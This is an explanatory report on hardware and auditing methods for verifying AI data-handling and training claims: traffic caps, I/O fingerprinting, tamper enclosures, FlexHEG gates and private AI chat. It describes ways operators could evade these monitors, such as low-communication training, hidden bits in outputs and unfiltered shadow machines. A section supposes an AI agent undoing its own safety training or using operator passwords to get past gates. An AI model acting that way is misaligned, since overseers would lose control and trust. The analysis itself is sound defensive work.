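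The barrier also has to store the reference counts, which are secret. Glaser and colleagues proposed recording them as holes in a punched card. The device would calculate and display a fingerprint of the card. Inspectors could then confirm at every visit that the host was using the same card, without learning what was on it. They also tested the comparison on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, which passed all 100 times. This shows that the method reliably accepts the real object, but the test included no fakes. The evidence that the method rejects a wrong object comes from the laboratory sources.

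The prototype didn't completely solve the problem of trust. The Apple IIe contains other chips, and the researchers added two circuit boards of their own, whose designs they published. A modern factory could also make an altered 6502 that looked like an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways of checking the actual chips with X-rays or confirming their age.

### Keeping the critical part small

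The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, about 12.5 million times as many as the 6502. An inspector who checked one transistor a second would finish the 6502 in 71 minutes and the HC1 in about 1,700 years. In the warhead device, the 6502 does the whole calculation. It cannot replace an AI chip, but a small circuit could control what data leaves an AI product.

The person detector's output circuit would need far fewer transistors than a 6502, so an auditor could check it completely, as laboratories do with data diodes. The vendor also benefits, because it can publish the output circuit's design without revealing anything about its AI chip.

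This doesn't help verify a claim that the chip inside never trains. The auditor also has to confirm that data can leave only through the output circuit, by inspecting the rest of the machine and the building around it.

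## How auditors can check a whole installation

A server with a verified AI chip also contains parts that nobody has verified. An ordinary processor feeds data to the chip, a drive stores the software, and a network card connects the machine to others. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine remotely, often over its own cable. Even if an auditor proves that the chip cannot change a model's weights, that doesn't cover the graphics processors in the next rack, which may receive a copy of the same data.

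Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about the part it examined and still wrong about the overall risk. This can happen when safe components form an unsafe assembly, or when the operator changes the system after the audit (configuration drift). These problems undermine the premises, in the argument for data safety, that the data reaches only the examined part and that nothing changes later. Checking those premises requires looking at the whole installation.

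### Inspecting the site

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers how rival states could check each other's data centres. Inspectors would walk through the building and compare its layout, hardware and connections with what the operator had declared. They would learn few secrets, because looking at a rack does not reveal a model's weights or a customer's files.

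A hospital could send an auditor to its vendor for the same purpose. The auditor would need an inventory of everything that can compute or store data, including the drives and management controllers. The auditor would then have to trace every cable to its other end, because one cable to an unlisted machine can make the chip's limits irrelevant. The auditor would also have to check that nobody has opened the enclosure, which may be a case, a rack or a whole room. Finally, the auditor would have to compare everything with the records of the last visit.

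The inventory is the hardest part because the auditor has to show that nothing is missing from it. Harack and colleagues point out that this gets harder as electronics shrink. An inspector is unlikely to spot a fingernail-sized microSD card in a hall full of servers, but it can hold a terabyte, enough for about 4,400 years of the clinic's consultations at 225 megabytes a year.

Inspectors would do most of their work at the start. They would return when the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment, when the other side demanded a visit, and at random. Cameras and other sensors would monitor the site between visits. Harack and colleagues mention identifying individual chips with adhesive glitter, whose random pattern an inspector can compare with an earlier photograph. Frequent full inspections of the world's AI chips would be infeasible because there are millions of them, but the number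 of chips would not be an obstacle at a hospital with one rack.

### How much access auditors would get

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | Access most relevant to hardware | Estimated cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
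|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's written statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Records of how the company allocates computing power | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Detailed logs of computing use, and authority to examine any system | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Short-notice site inspections, hardware attestation and destructive tests of sample hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

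Auditors would see the most sensitive material on monitored devices or at the company's premises. The two higher levels also include continuous monitoring, and at level 3 a certificate would become invalid if the system changed significantly.

A vendor could pass an audit at level 1 or 2 without anyone opening a server, and even level 3 assumes that nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain. A customer with a question about hardware therefore needs some of the methods from level 4. Inspecting the few racks that handle one hospital's data should cost much less than a full level 4 audit, because the proposal covers whole companies, including their management and safety culture.

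### Limiting traffic between machines

An interconnect limit caps the traffic between groups of chips so that each group can serve users but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. In a large training run, many copies of the model process different examples and exchange gradients after each step so that every copy makes the same update. Copies that only answer users don't need to exchange data with each other.

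Scher and Thiergart suggested such limits in 2024, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They first estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If each group of chips sends and receives that much every 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second. For inference, they assumed a group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second. Rounding both figures to powers of ten, training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

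The prototype was two machines connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, each with two Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Software on each machine measured the traffic and raised an alarm if it was too high. In the training tests, the machines jointly fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model, and the traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. When the machines answered text requests, the traffic was about 10 kilobytes a second.

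Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second for this setup. Image generation came closest to the cap among the inference tests, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds. Video generation needed less bandwidth because the machines spent longer computing between transfers. Bigger installations would need a higher cap, since the estimate for a group of 72 chips exceeds 1 megabyte a second.

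They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication. The two machines each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their changes. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the machines still exchanged data in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm. Under a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending the 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, compared with almost four months for the 10 terabytes.

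So the cap slows low-communication training of an 8-billion-weight model but does not make it impractical. It is much more effective against large models. Exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients just once would take more than 15 days, unless the operator found a way to compress them.

The operator could easily cheat the prototype by falsifying the readings, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. The software also reports only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go undetected until they reached a separate limit of 2 gigabytes an hour. A hard cap on transfer speed would avoid the timing problem, but at 1 megabyte a second, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest making exceptions for rare transfers, or having a server that the auditor trusts check the weights and load them at full speed.

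The experiments did not include adapters or reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so it may need much less network traffic than ordinary training. The experiments also used only four processors, far fewer than a commercial data centre has. The results are good evidence that ordinary training and inference produce very different network traffic, but a determined operator might still be able to train a model without producing the traffic typical of training.

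### What a traffic cap does for customer data

The cap does almost nothing to stop a vendor from training on a customer's files. Llama 3.1 8B and an adapter fit comfortably on one of the prototype's 80-gigabyte processors, and training on a year of the clinic's consultations would take only a few hours. The training would happen inside one machine, so no gradients would cross the capped link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the cap does not prevent such small training runs.

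Spreading the work over several machines wouldn't expose it either. The adapter described earlier for this model is 42 megabytes, so the machines could exchange a complete copy every 42 seconds without exceeding the cap.

A cap of 1 megabyte a second is also a weak barrier to copying. If the operator put the same cap on the connection to the outside world, 86.4 gigabytes could leave in a day, and a year of the clinic's consultations could be copied out in under four minutes. Even at 20 kilobytes a second, just enough for the answers of one chip producing 10,000 tokens a second, copying them would take only about three hours.

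Protecting their own models is a better reason for AI companies to limit outgoing traffic. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a thief would need days to copy them out under such a limit. Customers' documents are usually far smaller and would take less time to steal.

A cap can therefore support the claim that a set of machines is not jointly training a large model, as long as the auditor knows that no other links connect them. That claim may matter a great deal to a regulator or treaty partner. The cap cannot support a claim that nobody trains on a customer's data, keeps it or passes it on. The trusted loading server might be more useful to customers than the cap, because it could reject any model that wasn't on an approved list. A vendor that trained a model on customers' files elsewhere would then be unable to load it.

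### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A more thorough approach is to record the traffic and check its contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that intercept or copy traffic, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would calculate a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses, for every group of data packets. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The operator could not substitute a false record later, because its hash would not match the one the auditor holds.

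A dishonest operator might try to hide messages in the packets' technical fields or in their timing. The device would therefore overwrite those fields and release packets on a fixed schedule. Because some fields have to be random for security, the operator and the auditor would each contribute a random number and combine the two so that neither could choose the result.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The cable to the auditor would pass through an optical splitter, which can be as simple as fused glass fibres, and the operator would get a copy of everything sent. The operator could then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the auditor's equipment had sent nothing else. The parts that both sides have to examine are mostly glass, which avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting chips.

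The hashes become useful when the auditor asks about them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the procedure:

1. The auditor chooses some of the hashes at random, possibly long after the traffic passed.
2. The operator puts the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own building. It adds the details needed to repeat the work, such as the exact weights, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.
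3. Computers belonging to the operator, the auditor and a third party each check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
4. Programs on those computers check whether the work followed the agreed rules.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict. The customers' data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips, but repeating a computation doesn't destroy anything. An auditor could therefore run the 30,000 checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that affected one record in 10,000.

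These records would be much better evidence about data misuse than a traffic cap. If the vendor trained an adapter on a customer's files and used it, the system's answers would generally stop matching those from the declared weights. If the vendor sent the files somewhere, the record would contain outgoing data that could not have resulted from any customer's request.

The vendor could still hide data inside genuine answers if it controlled the answers and had an accomplice to receive them. Small rounding differences can change which tokens a repeated computation chooses, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak the clinic's yearly consultations in 45 seconds. A single chip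 at that speed could leak only 200 bits a second and would need 104 days to leak the consultations, but it could send the 80-kilobyte record of a zeroth-order training run in under an hour. This channel would close if the auditor could reproduce every computation exactly, and researchers have made progress towards that.

The taps also have to be the only way for data to leave. A machine might send signals by radio or through its power supply, and Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, the clinic's consultations would take three weeks to leak. Both papers describe designs, and nobody has yet demonstrated the complete system.

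### The cost to privacy, and a check on memory

Recording all traffic creates a new privacy problem because the operator has to keep customers' conversations for as long as an auditor might ask about them. Anthropic's customers objected to having theirs kept for 30 days. Cankaya would let the operator regenerate data instead of storing it, but nobody can regenerate a customer's question once it is deleted.

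An auditor could choose the samples within minutes so that the operator could delete the rest. The auditor would then be unable to re-examine old records with better software, an ability Cankaya counts among the system's advantages. Long storage may be worth the risk for a treaty between rival states, but choosing quickly seems better for a service that promises zero retention. Customers of that service would have to accept that the operator keeps a small sample of their conversations a little longer.

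Auditors can use a different check for promises about data retention. An auditor who knows how much memory a machine has can fill all of it with random data, then request the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine secretly still held a customer's files, it would not have room for all the random data and would sometimes fail to return what was requested. The auditor would need about 13,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of detecting 225 megabytes hidden in a terabyte of memory.

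The data must be random because the machine could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved. The auditor also has to time the answers or disconnect the machine, since it could otherwise fetch the missing data from another machine. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a group of AI servers this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing their drives would take several hours. An operator could do that between customers but not after every request. The check also comes too late if somebody has already copied the files to another machine, and it may not reach the spare capacity in flash drives.

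### Sealed enclosures

All of these checks can fail if someone alters the equipment between visits. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows signs of having been opened, while a *tamper-responsive* one detects the intrusion and acts, for example by erasing its encryption keys or destroying the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls with an embedded wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A capacitor could then release enough voltage to ruin the chip.

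A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and probably doesn't need a battery, but the auditor has to come back and inspect it to detect tampering. By then, the customer's data may have been taken months earlier. The enclosure still deters a vendor that would lose its business if anyone discovered the tampering.

Enclosures can surround one chip, a rack or a whole data centre. A large enclosure is easier to design, but technicians have to open it more often because it contains more parts that can fail. Cooling is also difficult because a modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that removes the heat has to pass through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around the chips' computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted.

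### FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne would use such an enclosure to protect a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would sit beside the AI chip, check what it was doing and enforce rules. They call the system *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls, so the guarantee processor could block work that broke the rules. One way to add this to existing designs would be to replace the network card.

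The guarantee processor could be small and have a published design, which would make it far easier for outsiders to check than the AI chip. It could also issue a signed certificate that a rule had been followed, without revealing the data or the model.

Guarantee processors are a natural way to enforce rules about large training runs, because the processors on many chips could jointly count the operations. A rule against training on customers' files would be harder to write. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single chip's work may look like ordinary matrix multiplication, and adapter training can fit on a single chip. They suggest that the hardware could accept work only through a limited set of approved functions. For a customer's purposes, that set would have to exclude both training and loading new adapters.

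FlexHEG would gate training. The AI chip would keep all the circuits it needs to train, but the guarantee processor would block it from using them. Petrie and Aarne want the rules to keep up with new technology, so they made them changeable. An update would take effect once enough of the authorised parties had approved it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes another gate, with thousands of small security blocks spread through each chip that together stop it from running without authorisation.

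A gate with several keyholders is much better than one that the vendor controls alone. If an update needed signatures from the vendor, a regulator and a group representing hospitals, a new owner of the vendor could not lift the restriction on its own. A tamper-responsive enclosure should destroy the chip if someone breaks in, before anyone could use it to train. But if all the keyholders approved a change, or a court ordered them to, the chip could start training on patients' records without anyone touching the hardware.

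## Which adversaries and failures the guarantee covers

A gate with several keyholders stops a vendor that acts alone, but not a court that orders all of them to open it. Whether a hardware limit protects data therefore depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, what access they have and what they want. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling deployed AI models, such as output filters and rate limits. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. Thirteen are adequate against an unskilled user, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible because most of these controls need the operator's cooperation.

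To compare hardware limits the same way, suppose the clinic's transcription box comes in three versions, and the harmful function is saving consultations. The function is absent if the box has no drive and its software is in read-only memory. It is gated if the box has a drive but the firmware blocks saving consultations to it without the vendor's key. It is unexposed if the box has a drive and no lock, but the official software has no feature for saving consultations.

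### Mistakes, curiosity and break-ins

A careless technician might switch on a log during a repair and forget to switch it off. The box with no drive would still save nothing. The locked box is safe if the technician has no key, but a vendor's engineer could unlock it and forget to lock it again. The unlocked box has no saving feature to switch on by mistake. However, many operating systems write the contents of memory to a drive when a program crashes or memory runs short, so parts of a consultation could end up there. This could also happen on the locked box if the lock covers only the official saving feature.

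A curious employee is more dangerous because they act on purpose. If the box has no drive, they cannot make it save their neighbour's consultation. A lock stops only employees without a key, and 45 people had the highest level of access to the airport scanners. With the unlocked box, an employee would have to write their own program. Few receptionists could do that unaided, but an AI coding assistant makes it easier, as it did for the developer who trained models on Apple's Neural Engine.

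A remote intruder who can run programs on the unlocked box can use its drive. On the locked box, the intruder also needs a stolen key or a flaw in the firmware. Either box could then save months of consultations for the intruder to collect all at once. On a box without a drive, the intruder can still copy consultations but has to send each one out as it happens, which gives the clinic more chances to notice. Restarting that box also removes the intruder's program, because the box has nowhere to keep it when the power is off.

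### A company that changes its mind

Companies can change their privacy policies quickly, as Meta did in May 2026. On May 8 it removed the option to use end-to-end encryption in Instagram direct messages, although it had promised since 2019 to extend such encryption across its services, according to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026). Meta said that few people used the option. Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* reports that critics replied that Meta had hidden the option and never advertised it. On May 13, Meta launched a chatbot mode whose conversations it said it could not read.

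If the transcription company changed its policy or its owner, it could open the locked box with its key and update the software on the unlocked one. Only the box without a drive would need new hardware. A lock would also hold if only the clinic had the key and the vendor could not replace the firmware that checks it.

### Orders to hand over data

A court can order a company to produce data that exists. News organisations and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and later agreed to 20 million. OpenAI then proposed handing over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a US district judge upheld an order for all 20 million in January 2026. The judge accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but considered it adequately protected by the reduction to 20 million, the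 removal of identifying details, and restrictions on how the parties could use the material.

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, had little to hand over when a US grand jury demanded information about 37 phone numbers. The subpoena asked only when each account was created and when it last connected. Signal (2026) reports that seven of the numbers had no account and that it had no relevant information for another 24, so it produced records for six. It could not produce messages or contact lists because it never had access to them.

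A promise to delete data later is weak protection against a court, which can suspend the deletion. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but a 2025 court order required it to stop doing so until September 26, 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had never stored their data.

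Signal and OpenAI could both start storing more data by changing their software, so neither case shows how a court would treat a machine with no storage. Such a machine could not produce last month's conversations under any order. But while running, it holds the current conversation in readable form, and a government could order its operator to attach a recorder.

### Orders to change the machine

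In the UK, section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister give a postal or telecommunications operator a *technical capability notice*, which requires the operator to be able to assist with surveillance warrants. The minister has to consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner has to approve it. It can cover equipment that the operator owns or runs and the removal of "electronic protection" that the operator has applied to data. Operators outside the UK can also receive notices.

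In January 2025 the British government used this power against Apple's Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if it receives a warrant. Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data* describes a court document, based on assumed facts, in which the notice required Apple to maintain a way to disclose backup data from users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the feature from the UK in February.

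Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that the government later dropped this demand and issued a notice limited to British users, which Apple is also challenging. Officials refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that a tribunal confirmed its existence in November 2026 and will consider in 2027 whether the notice was lawful. The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions instead of technology companies.

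In the Apple case, a government made the company stop offering the encryption, though nobody had broken it. This is a counterexample to Infosecurity Magazine's argument that a cryptographic guarantee does not depend on who wins the next election.

A missing circuit would give hardware already in use more protection than this. If the transcription company received such an order, it could unlock the locked boxes remotely and send the others an update, perhaps in secret. To add drives to the boxes without them, it would have to send technicians to every clinic. An order could still require the next model to have a drive. The company could also comply much more easily on servers in its own data centre than on boxes that clinics own, because it can refit its servers without a customer seeing.

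The US statute that requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible does not authorise police to require any "specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations", according to the text on GovInfo, but this limits only the powers under that statute. Gulf News' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* reports that a Canadian bill before the Senate in November 2026 would make companies develop technical capabilities for extracting information and keep more metadata. The government denies that this would compel companies to build back doors, but a company required to keep metadata could no longer argue that it never had any.

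### Owners, vendors and states

The data may need protection from the device's owner. If the clinic wanted to secretly archive its patients' voices, it would have the box and as much time as it needed. A lock might delay the clinic until somebody published a way around it, as happened with Nvidia's limited graphics cards. An unlocked drive would hardly delay it. If the box had no drive, the clinic couldn't create one with software, but it could attach one if there was a suitable connector, or put a voice recorder on the desk.

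A dishonest vendor might lie about the drive, so the claim that it is absent can be trusted only if an independent person has opened the device and checked. The vendor also has the key to its own lock and can write software that uses any unexposed function.

A chip factory can add a hidden circuit, and a state can combine every method available to the other adversaries. It may order one company to cooperate, bribe an employee at another and intercept a delivery. Attestation is also vulnerable to these adversaries. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever controls a chip maker's keys could in principle sign a convincing report for software that no real chip is running. Leaving the function out of the hardware remains the strongest defence, but the customer has to inspect the delivered hardware well enough to find a deliberate change.

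The table shows whether each limit keeps the function unavailable on the machine in question. Even where it does, someone may be able to copy the data to another machine.

| Adversary | Absent function | Gated function | Unexposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Stops them | Usually stops them | Usually stops them |
| Curious employee | Stops them | Stops those without a key | Stops those without the skill |
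| Remote intruder | Stops them | Stops them until they find a key or flaw | Does not stop them |
| Company with a new policy or owner | Stops it until it replaces the hardware | Fails unless someone else controls the gate | Does not stop it |
| Court or government | Protects existing machines until a refit | Fails if the company can open the gate | Delays it while the company writes software |
| Device's owner | Stops them unless they add hardware | Delays them | Barely delays them |
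| Dishonest vendor | Works only with an independent check | Fails if the vendor has the key | Does not stop it |
| Chip factory or state | Works only if inspection would find the change | Unreliable | Does not stop it |

A disabled function behaves like an absent one for most of these adversaries. The exceptions are the vendor and the factory, which could supply a chip with the fuse intact.

### Harms that the limit does not address

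Some privacy harms happen even when the hardware works as promised. For example, a model may have memorised someone's address from web pages during its original training, and running the model on a chip that cannot train will not remove the address.

A service can also reveal one customer's data to another without changing the model. Many companies let a model search a store of documents and add the relevant ones to its prompt. If a law firm put all its clients' files in one store and set the permissions wrongly, an ordinary answer to one client could include another's contract, even though the chip was only doing inference. To prevent this, the firm needs separate stores or reliable permission checks.

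The intended output can cause harm too. Meta plans to offer private processing for its AI glasses, so that even Meta cannot read what the wearer asks. This hardware limit protects the wearer from Meta, but it does not protect a passer-by whom the wearer films. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, objects that private processing does nothing about the spread of everyday devices with built-in cameras and microphones (Fried, 2026, *Meta's new motto*).

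Users may also send their data outside the protected environment. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI assistant in such an environment on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is running the right program. But the program sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude, which is outside the environment, so Anthropic receives the data. The system works as designed, but the user has misunderstood where the protection ends.

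Meta's private chat mode has a smaller opening of this kind. Its web searches leave the protected environment and go through Meta's systems to outside search companies. According to Tech Times, Meta allows up to five searches per prompt, of up to 100 characters each, and says it separates them from the user's identity. Five searches can hold about 80 words in total, enough for a rare diagnosis, a medicine and the name of a small town, which together could identify someone even without an account name.

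### The AI system as the adversary

An AI system might itself act against the wishes of the people running it. If it had access to its own weights and to hardware that could train it, it could try to remove the effects of its safety training. Read-only weights prevent this on the chip that holds them. They also keep the running model the same as the one people tested, though the tests may have missed a prompt that makes it behave badly.

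An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights are fixed. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when developers give it tools and a lasting memory. Such an agent could save a note, read it later and act differently because of it. If it could also rent a server, it could train another model there. An auditor would therefore have to examine the agent's memory, tools and accounts as well as the chip.

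The model can also do harm through outputs it is allowed to produce, without any change to its weights. An assistant with permission to send emails can send a fraudulent one, and a transcription model can leave an allergy out of a patient's notes.

Hardware can sometimes limit a system's physical actions. Gloria Z mentions robots that can lift only five kilograms or move only ten centimetres a second, which makes injuries less likely even if the safety training fails. The limit holds whatever commands the model sends, just as a slow output pin limits how fast a sensor can send data whatever program it runs. Force limits can help prevent crushing injuries, but a weak, slow robot can still put the wrong pill in a cup, so designers need another check for that error.

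Gating a function or leaving it unexposed is less reliable protection against an AI agent that administers the machine, because the agent may have the operator's passwords and may be good at finding undocumented functions. Its access is comparable to that of an employee or an intruder in the table, but it can work much faster. An operator that wants a gate to restrict the agent has to keep the key where the agent cannot reach it.

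### Privacy and abuse monitoring

If an operator cannot see conversations, it cannot review them for misuse. Meta accepted this limit when it launched Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on May 13, 2026. The mode runs in a trusted execution environment on AMD processors and, like Apple's service, uses another company's relay to hide the user's internet address. Meta says in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody else, including Meta, can read the conversations. As with other trusted execution environments, storage is only gated, and the known attacks on such environments could undermine Meta's claim.

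Social Media Today's *Meta adds incognito AI chats to WhatsApp* calls the launch reckless and raises the possibility that people will use the mode to learn how to build a bomb or get wrong medical advice from it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, thinks questions to an AI should remain private, but told the BBC that users are putting a great deal of trust in it not to mislead them. Missing records also make it harder to hold a company responsible. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) notes that lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT have relied on chat logs. In one, a family alleges that a teenager died after ChatGPT wrongly answered a question about combining two drugs.

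Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, replied that the model has safeguards and will refuse harmful requests or steer the conversation elsewhere. According to Good Morning America, he also told reporters that people ask AI systems meaningful questions about their lives and shouldn't always have to share that information with the companies that run them. This is a good argument for private chats about health or money. The safeguards are a weaker answer to deliberate misuse, because locking the phone ends the session and erases its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). An attacker can therefore keep trying new versions of a forbidden prompt, a pattern Anthropic stores conversations to detect.

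Gloria Z argues that privacy and monitoring are compatible if the monitoring also happens inside the protected environment. She developed the proposal during a fellowship at MIRI, but it does not necessarily represent the institute's views. Every prompt would go through safety filters, and a second private system would decide what to do with anything they flagged. The software would also log the computation used for each request, but not the conversation. Auditors could use attestation to check that the hardware was running this software without reading anyone's messages.

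The second system matters because filters raise many false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the second system were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 90 dangerous conversations and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged. But two AI models may well misclassify the same conversation, and no person would read it to correct the error.

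Someone worried about misuse could object that this still examines only one conversation at a time. The environment could count each user's refused prompts and block the user once the count reached a limit, without saving any text. This would require a lasting pseudonym for each user, so the service could no longer claim to keep nothing. It would also miss an attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts. For models that can help with serious cyberattacks, these gaps may justify keeping conversations for a short time, as Anthropic does.

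A privacy critic could object that a filter for bomb-making instructions could just as easily look for political dissent, and that a government might order the change under a law like the UK's. Under the proposal, outsiders could notice the new filter because it would change the program's fingerprint, but only if the fingerprint covers everything that affects the filter. Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits, when it audited WhatsApp's design, stressed the danger of settings that the fingerprint leaves out. Such a setting could switch off a safety filter or switch on a log without changing the fingerprint.

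Someone also has to keep the public record of fingerprints up to date. According to TechRepublic, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the logs for Meta's system in May and reported that 30 had never moved past their initial state and 10 had not been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could have detected a change at the time, though it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

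Under the proposal, an operator could also evade regulators by running a second virtual machine without filters beside the approved one, whose attestation would still be valid. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 chips could divert 1 per cent of its computing power and perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. The second machine is less of a risk to private users, because their devices should send data only to the approved one.

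Filters don't solve the problem of missing evidence either. An operator could let users keep an encrypted transcript on their own devices, so that they or their families could use it in a complaint without the company ever having a copy. People who share a phone with someone they fear would need a way to turn this off.
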